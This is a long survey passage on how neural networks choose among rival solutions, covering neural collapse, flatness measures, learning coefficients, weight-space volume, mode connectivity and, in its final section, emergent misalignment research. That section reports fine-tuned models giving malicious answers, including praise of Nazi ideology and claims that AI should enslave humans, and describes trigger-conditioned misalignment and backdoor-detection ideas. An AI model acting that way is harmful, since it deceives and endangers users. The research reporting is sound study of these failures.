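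The bound also shows why this account does not extend to shortcuts. If the class mean is on the wrong side of the boundary, the bound is 100% whatever the variance. This happens when a network follows the shortcut and the class consists of conflict examples. Reducing the variance would then only make the wrong answers more consistent.

### Biased image data

Collapse can also begin around a shortcut and then stop. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which most images of each class had the same type of corruption, such as noise. The other 5% had corruption that did not match their class.

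Training had two stages. In the first, which lasted about 60 epochs, accuracy on the matching images rose quickly and NC1, NC2 and NC3 all fell, as they would on the way to full collapse. In the second, the network began to fit the exceptions. Their training loss eventually reached zero, but accuracy on images of this kind stayed low and the collapse measures stopped improving. On the unbiased version of the data, all three measures continued towards zero.

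A stall like this could be a warning sign. However, Wang and colleagues point out that if every training image had followed the shortcut, collapse would have been complete, as on unbiased data. The warning therefore appears only when the training set contains exceptions to the shortcut, in which case an analyst could test the network on more of them. It can also be a false alarm, because AdamW, a shallow network or mislabelled examples can leave collapse incomplete.

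Wang and colleagues also used the symmetric arrangement to reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut. During training, they gave the output layer a second, fixed set of features that encoded each image's corruption type as one corner of the arrangement. These features already supplied the shortcut, so training put less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. At test time they set the fixed features to zero. Accuracy on an unbiased test set rose from 39.5% to 65.3%, compared with 62.4% for the best competing method. Random vectors worked much worse than the symmetric ones. The method requires knowing the shortcut and labelling it in every training image.

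### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining can reduce reliance on a shortcut with less computation. It keeps a trained network's features, resets the output layer and retrains that layer on held-out data. Earlier studies found that this could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data, which was hard to explain.

Hill and colleagues first proposed that neural collapse biases the output layer, because the training features of each class shrink to a mean that the majority group dominates. Held-out features have not collapsed, so they reasoned that gradient descent on these features could find a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more equally.

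They tested this explanation on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI and found evidence against it. NC1 fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The networks had not collapsed, so collapse could not explain why retraining helped.

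The margin part of the explanation also failed. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had not converged to the max-margin solution, which is consistent with the slow logarithmic rate of convergence. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data correlated only weakly with its test accuracy (between −0.14 and 0.53).

Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for each stage of training. Retraining helped significantly only when the held-out data were more balanced than the original training data. Earlier studies had sometimes introduced this balance without noticing it. One method, for example, gives more weight to held-out examples that the original network gets wrong, and many of these belong to minority groups.

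Four standard shortcut benchmarks test how far endpoint theory applies. With ordinary training lengths, the networks were not close enough to neural collapse or the max-margin limit for either to explain the result, but the number of examples in each group explained it.

### Collapse in language models

Next-token prediction is classification with one class per token, but it doesn't meet the usual conditions for collapse. Vocabularies have far more tokens than the last layer has dimensions, so the fully symmetric arrangement is impossible. Some tokens are also much more common than others, and pretraining does not normally enter the terminal phase.

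Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for partial collapse anyway. They trained transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on simple children's stories for up to ten epochs, using a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. As models grew and trained for longer, the features that preceded each token varied less and the class means spread more evenly over a sphere. The alignment between class means and output weights did not improve, but it became more uniform across tokens.

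Models with more collapse also predicted held-out stories better. This correlation held among models that differed only in their random seed, so model size cannot fully explain it. But the held-out stories came from the same source as the training stories, so the correlation is not evidence about how models handle conflict examples.

### Structure that appears early and fades

A long context usually appears only once in a language model's training data, so its only label is the token that followed it. With such labels, complete collapse would erase similarities in meaning between contexts that have different next tokens, yet language models clearly represent these similarities. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, investigated this discrepancy with artificial languages in which they knew the similarities exactly.

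The simplest language has 800 examples and eight labels. Each label combines one of two colours (red or blue) with one of four shapes (circle, square, triangle or star). Each input has three tokens. For example, if they are a unique number, "dark red" and "small circle", the correct label is "red circle". Each colour and each shape has three variants, so no input token simply means red. The labels are eight unrelated tokens, and the loss gives no partial credit for predicting "red square" instead of "red circle".

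Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with one to eight layers and widths from 4 to 64, using Adam on the full dataset for 10,000 epochs. At each checkpoint they calculated the dot products between the last-layer features of all 800 examples and measured how strongly these correlated with two ideal patterns. The table shows both patterns for a red circle.

| Compared with | Attributes shared | Cosine after full collapse |
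|---|---|---|
| Another red circle | 2 | 1 |
| A red square | 1 | −1/7 |
| A blue circle | 1 | −1/7 |
| A blue square | 0 | −1/7 |

By epoch 30, the similarity between two examples' features in the largest model closely tracked how many attributes the examples shared. Red circles were closer to red squares than to blue squares, although nothing in the labels rewarded this. In some models, the correlation with the shared-attribute pattern came close to 1. This correlation later declined, while the correlation with the collapsed pattern kept rising. By epoch 10,000, the largest model's features mainly reflected whether two examples had the same label. Larger models followed both patterns more closely, so the early structure did not arise because the last layer was too small.

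Examples with the same label also share both attributes, so even a completely collapsed network would have a raw correlation of 0.71 with the shared-attribute pattern. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. The structure still rose early and then declined.

A simpler model may explain this order. It represents each input as the sum of one vector per token, rescaled to length 1. A particular shade of red appears in about 133 of the 800 examples and a particular kind of circle in about 67, but each number appears in only one. Early gradient steps therefore mostly move the vectors for colours and shapes, so examples that share a colour or shape move together. Later, the vector for the unique number can adjust each example separately, so the features become nearly free, as in the unconstrained-features model.

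Zhao and colleagues proved parts of this account. Under certain conditions on the starting weights, the first step of gradient descent moves the features towards the shared-attribute pattern. If training reaches a global minimum, the features are fully collapsed. Without the rescaling, the features keep the shared-attribute structure.

Results were similar in two languages that were more complex, though the collapse was less complete. One used a sentence template in which some verb categories were much more common than others. In the other, the words' positions in a grammatical tree determined which word controlled the label, and narrow models kept more of the early structure than wide ones. All these models saw the same examples thousands of times, and the team left training on fresh text for future work.

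### Deciding when to stop

Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether models perform better on new data when the shared-attribute structure is strongest, so their experiments do not support stopping training at that point. The right time to stop also depends on what the network is for.

Further training may improve accuracy on more data from the same source while the within-class variance is still falling, and Sakamoto and Sato suggest tracking the variance for this purpose. It is best measured on held-out examples, together with the distances between class means, so that a general shrinking of the features is not mistaken for progress. If the variance has levelled off and the time since the network fitted its training data is several times 1/(ηλ), collapse gives little reason to continue training.

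An analyst who wants to reuse the features for another task should keep earlier checkpoints. They can train a small classifier on the features from each checkpoint to predict an attribute such as colour, then choose the checkpoint whose classifier predicts it most accurately. Earlier layers are another option, since Zhao and colleagues found that the shared-attribute structure could remain visible there after it had weakened in the last layer.

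Early checkpoints might also give a clue about shortcuts. Suppose the classes are red circles, orange stars, blue squares and green rectangles. The network is probably responding to colour if the class means of red circles and orange stars start out close together, and to shape if those of blue squares and green rectangles do. After full collapse, all four means are equally far apart, so they no longer provide this clue. The published experiments didn't test this idea, because their labels depended on both attributes, so the analyst would still need to check the guess by showing the network a red square.

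## Measuring the loss surface around the trained weights

Two networks that rely on different features can have identical last-layer arrangements. The loss surface around the final weights depends on every layer, so it may differ even when the last layers match. Researchers usually study this surface by changing the weights slightly and measuring how much the training loss rises. This needs no data beyond the training set, so it would be a convenient way to tell solutions apart if it worked.

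### Sharpness and the step size

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, which equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Moving the weights a small distance x from a minimum in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by ½hx². The slope at that point is hx, so a gradient step of size η changes the distance from x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, each step moves the weights further from the minimum, and gradient descent cannot converge to it.

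The step size can therefore rule out a solution. Take the two-layer diagonal network, whose score on the folded training example (3, 1) is 3u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, and train it with the squared loss ½(score − 1)². For any weights that fit the example exactly, the sharpness is

9(u₁² + v₁²) + u₂² + v₂².

The shortcut-only solution with two equal weights of 0.577 has a sharpness of 6, while the stable-only solution with two weights of 1 has a sharpness of 2. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent cannot settle at a solution with sharpness above 4, which rules out every solution that gets more than half of its score from the shortcut.

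The margin favours the shortcut-only solution because it needs smaller weights, but a large step size excludes it because the shortcut's larger input magnifies any change in those weights. If the stable feature had the larger input, a large step size would exclude the stable-only solution instead.

During full-batch gradient descent, sharpness often rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. With a step size of 0.01, two networks may both end up with a sharpness near 200 even if they learned different features, so the measurement may reflect the step size more than the solution. Training on random batches changes the limit, and with Adam the limit applies to the curvature rescaled by the optimizer's step size for each weight.

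With cross-entropy loss, sharpness also depends on the size of the scores. In the two-feature linear model, doubling the weights raises the training score from 3 to 6 and lowers the sharpness from 0.45 to 0.025, but changes no prediction. The four solutions in the first table of the two-feature example all have a score of 3, so they have the same sharpness. Before comparing the sharpness of two networks, an analyst should check that their training losses are similar.

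### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2017. They showed that different weights can compute exactly the same function but have arbitrarily different sharpness, as *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) explains. In the diagonal network, changing the stable weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) keeps their product at 1, so every prediction stays the same, but the sharpness rises from 2 to about 100.

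Petzka and colleagues responded with relative flatness, which combines the curvature with the size of the weights. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, calculate it for the output layer as

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ · trace(Hₛ,ₛ′),

where the sum runs over pairs of classes s and s′, wₛ is the weight vector for class s, and Hₛ,ₛ′ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to wₛ and wₛ′. Lower values mean a flatter solution. If the output weights become ten times larger and the features ten times smaller, the dot products grow by a factor of 100 and the second derivatives shrink by the same factor, so κ doesn't change.

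In the diagonal network, κ is 1 for both versions of the stable-only solution and for the shortcut-only solution, so the correction for rescaling also removes the difference between the two solutions.

Researchers are still looking for a better measure than relative flatness. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a soft rank of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature. They show that it captures the expected gap between training and test performance when a model's confidence is well calibrated and certain other conditions hold. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that one family of theoretical guarantees based on flatness is still sensitive to rescaling.

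### Flatness and unfamiliar data

Even a measure that is unaffected by rescaling may reflect how hard the task is. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, and gradually reduced the gap between the rings. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed. When the team randomized some labels instead, the networks became much sharper still and made more test errors. High sharpness can therefore come from memorization or from classes that lie close together.

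They then trained several kinds of image classifier with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat solutions. For each seed, all the versions started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The regularized networks often ended up sharper than the unregularized ones, and often also did better on corrupted photographs. Flatter solutions had smaller gaps between training and test performance among networks trained without regularization, but this pattern did not appear among those trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization.

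These results suggest that comparing the sharpness of networks trained in different ways is unreliable. They also provide little evidence about shortcuts, because corruption makes a photograph harder to recognize without necessarily making two features predict different labels. The grokking experiments that compared flatness with neural collapse have a similar limitation, since they tested accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data.

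The 100 BERT runs on sentence pairs are a more direct test, because they differed greatly in how much they relied on word overlap. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that sharpness predicted accuracy on the conflict examples poorly.

Flatness may still help with other forecasts. *TuneAhead* (2026) measures the average rise in loss after adding random noise to the weights, and uses it to help predict how well a language model will perform after fine-tuning. The paper avoids Hessian estimates because they are unstable and require a great deal of computation for large models. But a forecast of overall performance doesn't identify which of two equally accurate rules a model has learned.

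### The local learning coefficient

To define the local learning coefficient precisely, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient and c is a constant.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w². Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the allowed range of w by a factor of 10, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks by a factor of only 3.2, and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

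In a model with d weights and ordinary curvature in every direction, λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have lower values because many changes to their weights cancel out or have no effect. Smooth changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, so the rescaling objection does not apply. But λ does not always distinguish between competing solutions either. With squared loss, every exact fit in the diagonal network has λ = 1/2, because the one distinct training example constrains only one combination of the weights.

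The learning coefficient matters because it appears in a theorem from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Imagine drawing weights at random from a starting distribution and multiplying the probability of each draw by e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. After rescaling so that the total is 1, the result is the Bayesian posterior. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total before that rescaling, so the posterior favours regions with low free energy. For large n, the free energy is approximately

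nL + λ log n.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, and solution B has a loss of 0.012 and a λ of 10. A fits the data better but is more complex.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 355 | 81 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,315 | B |
| 250,000 | 3,121 | 3,124 | A, narrowly |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,138 | A |

The preference changes from B to A at about 250,000 examples, where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss (40/0.002 = 20,000). The change is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. Over about 5,000 examples, the odds go from roughly 100 to 1 in favour of B to roughly 100 to 1 in favour of A.

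Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this comparison to explain how alignment could fail even when the intended behaviour fits the data best. If the intended behaviour is complex, like solution A, and a simpler but misaligned behaviour fits almost as well, the posterior can favour the misaligned one until there are enough data.

If the two losses are equal, the free energies differ by 40 log n. Once n is large enough that the omitted terms don't matter, the solution with the lower coefficient has the lower free energy, and more data of the same kind widen the gap.

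This theorem is about Bayesian posteriors. A training run starts at one point and follows gradients for a limited time, and no general theorem guarantees that it ends in the region with the lowest free energy. In addition, n counts examples, not training steps, although researchers sometimes treat longer training as if it were more data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which this analogy worked. Transformers learning a regression task first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one.

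### A test on grokking

Grokking is the opposite change, from memorizing to generalizing, with a fixed training set. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) tests whether the learning coefficient falls during this change in two-layer networks with squared activations, trained on modular addition. The main experiment used a modulus of p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, with results averaged over 100 seeds.

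The estimated coefficient rose to a peak during the usual delay between the network fitting the training sums and generalizing, then fell as accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Although the estimate used only the training data, it contained information about generalization that training accuracy did not.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the coefficient, but these do not by themselves support the claim that the general solution is simpler. With p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units, the memorization formula gives at most pK/2, or 27,136, and the generalization formula gives K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896. These values are not directly comparable, because the memorization formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out two-thirds of the weights. The generalization formula also assumes that all the hidden units do different things, and a trained network may effectively use fewer.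 The evidence for a fall in complexity therefore comes from the measured curves.

The team also measured the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. It peaked and fell along with the learning coefficient during grokking, but after accuracy levelled off, the trace began to rise while the coefficient kept falling. One explanation is that weight decay removed unnecessary structure while the loss became steeper in the directions that still mattered.

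An analyst could use the same measurement to check whether a network changes solution late in training. A single value is harder to interpret, because the final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden units even though networks of every width learned to generalize. A value from one architecture therefore cannot serve as a benchmark for another. The experiments also covered only one kind of small network and did not compare rival solutions that both lasted to the end of training.

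### Local volume

The learning coefficient describes how a volume shrinks, but not how large it is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Their method estimates the probability that a network would behave like the trained one if all its weights were drawn from the distribution used to start training.

They first choose a limit on how much the network's behaviour may change. They measure the change with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities, and usually set the limit at an average of 0.01 nats. They then pick a random direction from the trained weights and search for the distance at which the network reaches this limit. They repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into a volume.

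For a network with N weights, each direction contributes to the region's volume in proportion to the distance the region extends that way, raised to the power N. With only 1,000 weights, a direction that extends 1% further contributes about 21,000 times as much. A few rare directions therefore make up almost the whole volume, and random sampling usually misses them. To find more of them, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. They use Adam's running averages of squared gradients to identify directions that are likely to be flat, which takes little extra computation. The volume estimate is still likely to be too low.

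Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a small language model. Describing such an unlikely draw would take about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 for each weight. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values, so comparisons between similar networks are more informative than the absolute numbers.

One such comparison used two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. Both fitted the CIFAR-10 training images, but the team had also trained one to perform badly on a separate set of images. This poisoned network ended with a smaller volume, which suggests a more complex solution. The difference appeared even when the team measured the volumes on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's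 only after about 30,000 steps, when their results on new images had begun to diverge.

Scherlis and Belrose hope that such measurements could eventually help detect backdoors or scheming. A hidden behaviour might need extra structure, as the poisoned network apparently did. But a shortcut is often simpler than the intended rule, as counting brackets is simpler than checking how they nest. A large volume would then be a reason to suspect the shortcut, so an analyst has to judge which rule is simpler before using volume as evidence for either.

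Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found a case in which the solution that generalized worse had the larger volume. They trained some networks on a small set of images and others on larger sets that included it, and all the networks fitted the small set. The networks trained on more images performed far better on new images but had much smaller volumes on the small set's loss surface. Solutions that generalize well therefore exist when data are scarce, but training rarely finds them.

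According to Fan and colleagues, adding data shrinks the regions around poor solutions more than those around good ones. Conflict examples might work the same way, by removing most of a large region of shortcut solutions. The team did not test this, but it would fit the large effects that a few such examples can have.

In their grokking experiments on addition modulo 97, they found that networks moved steadily from larger volumes to smaller ones, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that the learning coefficient fell, which suggests a simpler solution. Both results can be correct, because volume depends on the constant c as well as on λ. Suppose one solution has λ = 2 and volume ε², and another has λ = 1 and volume 0.001ε. At a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the first has ten times the volume of the second, but at ε = 0.0001 it has a tenth. The networks and training settings also differed, so this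 may not be the whole explanation.

### How closely training follows volume

If training reached solutions in proportion to their volumes, an analyst could predict their probabilities from the architecture and the data alone. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned from 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times with stochastic gradient descent and recorded the labels each run gave to 100 test images. They counted each distinct labelling of those images as one function.

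Mingard and colleagues compared how often training produced each function with its Bayesian probability, which is the chance that randomly drawn weights would compute it, given that they fit the training data. They estimated this probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network. The two figures usually agreed to within a factor of ten. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images, but a few dozen of them accounted for 90% of the training runs, and the same ones dominated the Bayesian estimate. They found similar agreement with other datasets, architectures and optimizers, and concluded that the architecture is the main source of the preference for functions that generalize.

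The experiment cannot distinguish between functions that agree on the test images. For example, networks that count brackets and networks that check nesting give the same answers on ordinary held-out strings, so this method would treat them as one function. Most runs also stopped as soon as the network classified every training example correctly, before the terminal phase of training could change the balance between features.

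The two-feature linear model shows how much a solution's share of the volume can differ from how often training reaches it. If we draw w₁ and w₂ independently from the same normal distribution and keep only the pairs that fit the training data, about 20% of those pairs classify the conflict example correctly. Gradient descent with cross-entropy loss, given enough time, always misclassifies it. The optimizer can also matter. In the version with five stable features, Euclidean length and the max norm lead to opposite answers.

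Other researchers see a weaker connection between a solution's volume and how often training finds it. Scherlis and Belrose think training real networks probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. One reason is that gradient descent moves quickly down steep directions and slowly along flat ones, so its final weights within a single basin don't follow the posterior distribution. They find it more plausible that volume determines how often training ends in one basin rather than another. Fan and colleagues describe gradient descent as only modestly biased towards large volumes. On two of their tasks, training found solutions with smaller volumes than others that were available, though there could be enough of these smaller solutions to take up more volume in total than the larger ones.

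Mingard and colleagues describe volume as a first-order explanation and say that training settings cause smaller differences. But a difference that is small across all functions can still determine which of two functions the network learns when the two are nearly tied given the data.

### Rival solutions in separate basins

Instead of measuring the region around one network, an analyst can check whether two networks lie in the same region. The simplest test averages their weights in different proportions,

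θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

and records the loss as α goes from 0 to 1. A barrier is a rise in loss above the straight line between the losses of the two networks. If there is no barrier, the networks are linearly connected.

Juneja and colleagues applied this test to the five BERT runs with the highest accuracy on the word-overlap conflict examples and the five with the lowest. Straight paths between runs in the same group had little or no barrier, but the loss on ordinary sentence pairs rose substantially along paths between the two groups.

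They then sorted all the runs into clusters by the largest barrier between any two points on each connecting line. A model's cluster predicted its accuracy on the conflict examples much better than sharpness did. Neither cluster had fully learned the intended rule. Models in the smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to syntax, but tended to treat a sentence as implying any complete phrase it contains. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the complete phrase "the artist slept" but does not imply it.

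A second task, judging whether two questions are duplicates, also produced clusters that predicted how models handled changes in word order. During fine-tuning, some models near the boundary between the clusters drifted towards the better one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. More training would therefore not have corrected most of the models that had started to ignore word order, and the team could have identified them from an early checkpoint.

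The method has limits. The clusters differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy, and they were poor predictors of a third kind of mistake, which involves sequences of neighbouring words. On a grammar task, only a few unusual runs fell outside the main cluster. Earlier work on image classifiers usually found a single basin after matching equivalent units, so separate clusters may be less common in those models.

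### Straight and curved paths

The diagonal network makes it possible to calculate a barrier exactly. The shortcut-only solution has weights of (0.577, 0.577, 0, 0) and the stable-only solution has weights of (0, 0, 1, 1). Halfway along the straight line between them, the training score is 0.5 instead of 1, and the squared loss is 0.125. But there is also a curved path with no loss at all. If s goes from 0 to 1 and the weights are

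u₁ = v₁ = √((1 − s)/3), u₂ = v₂ = √s,

the score is always 1. The network gradually exchanges one feature for the other without making an error on the training data.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in larger networks. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that depended on the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without it relied on the picture. They could not find a straight low-loss path between the two kinds of network, even after reordering equivalent units, but they easily found curved ones.

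They conjecture that if no straight path connects two networks, the networks must respond to different features. Their proof covers only a simplified model with one hidden layer. The conjecture makes an exception for symmetries of the architecture, which can put a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. In the diagonal network, for example, changing the stable weights from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) leaves the function the same, but the score at the midpoint is zero.

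A straight path of low loss can connect two networks that use different features. In the linear two-feature model, every mixture of the shortcut-only and stable-only solutions has the same training loss, so there is no barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest that competing solutions of similar complexity are the most likely to be linearly connected.

In a fine-tuning experiment, the team took a network trained on data in which 60% of the images had the box and fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without one. Its accuracy was then 75.7% on images with no box, but only 23.6% when the team put boxes in random positions. Fine-tuning with small or moderate learning rates had generally left networks linearly connected to the original and still reliant on the box. When the team instead trained the network to create a barrier between the old and new weights, and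 to give similar features to images with and without boxes, accuracy with random boxes was 73.4%.

Curved low-loss paths between trained networks are too common to distinguish competing solutions. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found such paths between independently trained image generators and between models that match images with captions. Even a rise in loss along the straight line between two networks is hard to interpret if they started from different random weights, because their units may be in a different order. The straight-line test is most useful for models fine-tuned from the same starting weights.

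An analyst with 50 such models could group them by the barriers between them, then test several from each group on conflict examples. Juneja and colleagues found that barriers in the training loss also predicted how models generalized, so the grouping requires no new data. Grouping may also separate models that follow a rule nobody had listed, although the analyst would still have to identify that rule.

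## Comparing narrow and broad misalignment in fine-tuned language models

The competing solutions so far have mostly been rules for classifying inputs. In a language model, they can also be behavioral tendencies, such as giving bad advice on one subject or being harmful in general. Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because researchers have trained both kinds of model on the same data and compared their weights.

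### An effect that few people expected

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology or saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, which is the rate mentioned earlier. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same fine-tuning, and the original GPT-4o never gave such answers.

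Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. The team therefore suspects that both the content of the answers and the apparent intent behind them matter.

Before publishing, the team showed researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to the team's own account in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The geometric explanation came afterwards, and Owain Evans, a team member, told 80,000 Hours that no earlier theoretical argument for the effect had been found.

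Later work found the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%.

### Two dispositions that fit the same data

Suppose every training example is a medical question with a subtly dangerous answer. A model could fit these data by learning to give bad medical advice only, or by learning to be harmful generally. Both dispositions produce the same answers on the training examples, so any question on another subject is a conflict example.

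In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggested that the broad behaviour arises because training rewards malice in one domain and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. This explains why training permits the broad solution, but not why training favours it over the narrow one, which the data permit just as much.

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) addressed that question in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They first needed an example of each solution. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice supplied the broad one, which gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty and minimized

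(loss on medical examples) + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects).

The first term teaches the bad medical advice, and the second keeps the model's predictions on other subjects close to what they were. The resulting models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but still gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical ones. The model can therefore represent the narrow solution, even though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

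The team used two restricted kinds of fine-tuning, which make the learned change easy to isolate. A low-rank adapter freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. If the rank is 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. A steering vector is even smaller. It is a single list of numbers added to the network's internal activations, and it is the same for every prompt. A narrow steering vector can therefore work only if the later layers process it differently on medical questions.

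### Efficiency, stability and the return to the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three ways.

The learned change can be written as a length r times a direction d. The team varied r and measured the medical loss at each length. A solution is more efficient than another if it has lower loss at the same length. This resembles comparing margins at a fixed weight norm, except that the norm is that of the change from the pretrained model.

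To test **stability**, they added noise perpendicular to d and measured how fast the medical loss grew. This test is related to the flatness measures in the previous section.

**Removing the penalty.** They took the narrow model and continued training it on the medical data alone.

The broad solution was more efficient and more stable. Once the penalty was gone, the narrow model moved back to the broad solution, and *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) notes that this took very little unpenalized training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that the broad solution has more influence on how the model handles the kind of text it saw in pretraining.

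The efficiency result follows partly from the experiment's design. The narrow model had to satisfy an extra requirement, so at a given length its medical loss can't be lower than that of the best model without that requirement. But the two losses could have been equal. Ordinary training could also have ended at an inferior broad solution because it found that one first. The efficiency gap and the return to the broad solution after the penalty was removed are evidence against both possibilities.

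The use of Euclidean length is another weak point. Fine-tuning usually relies on Adam or AdamW, and the margin theorems for Adam often involve the max norm instead. A ranking by Euclidean length is suggestive, but no theorem shows that it determines where these runs end.

### What an "if medical" condition costs

The proposed reason for the difference is that a narrow model has to become harmful only when the question is medical and otherwise behave as it did before, while a broad model doesn't have to distinguish medical questions from others.

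The two-feature example shows how this could work. Suppose the model represents each medical question with two features, one of size 3 for "someone is asking for advice" and one of size 1 for "the subject is medicine". A request for advice on another subject then has features (3, 0). Fine-tuning adds weights (w₁, w₂), which raise the score for a harmful answer by 3w₁ + w₂ on medical questions and by 3w₁ on others.

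| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights that raise the medical score by 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0, 1) |
| Their length | 0.32 | 1 |
| Rise on other questions | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rise on medical questions if the length is 1 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Change in the medical score from perpendicular noise of length 0.1 | 0 | up to 0.3 |

The broad solution is more efficient and more stable here because its weights point along the training examples. Changing the weights at right angles to those examples does not affect the medical score. Since efficiency and stability have the same cause in this linear model, they are not independent evidence. In a real network they can be partly independent, but probably not completely.

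The model also reproduces the return to the broad solution. As with the stable-only weights earlier, continued training adds multiples of (3, 1) to the narrow weights. When the medical score has risen from 1 to 2, the score on other questions has risen from 0 to 0.9.

This result depends on the sizes of the features. If "medicine" had size 3 and "advice" size 1, the smallest weights would be 0.3 on "medicine" and 0.1 on "advice", and the model's output on a question about another subject would rise by only 0.1. The model would stay nearly narrow without any penalty. So the claim that the condition requires much larger weights amounts to a claim that the original model represents the subject of a question less strongly than what the question has in common with others. One could measure this before fine-tuning.

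### Doubts about the explanation

Language models can learn to limit a behavior to certain conditions without a KL penalty. Betley's team trained models that were misaligned only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings, a format that resembles the training data. Models can evidently learn such a condition when it helps them fit the training data.

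These models also add a third rival to the list.

| Solution | Medical question | Everyday question | Everyday question that looks like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Broad | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Triggered by resemblance | Harmful | Mostly harmless | Harmful |

A rate of 0% on everyday questions rules out the second row but not the third. To confirm that a model is narrowly misaligned, an analyst should also test everyday questions written in the style of the medical ones.

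Evans raised a different objection in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that there is no full explanation yet and that neural networks can generally learn very specific, almost memorized behaviours. On the account Evans described, the assistant's character is what is simple. Internet text contains plenty of characters who are bad in many ways, but hardly any who are kind and honest except when writing Python.

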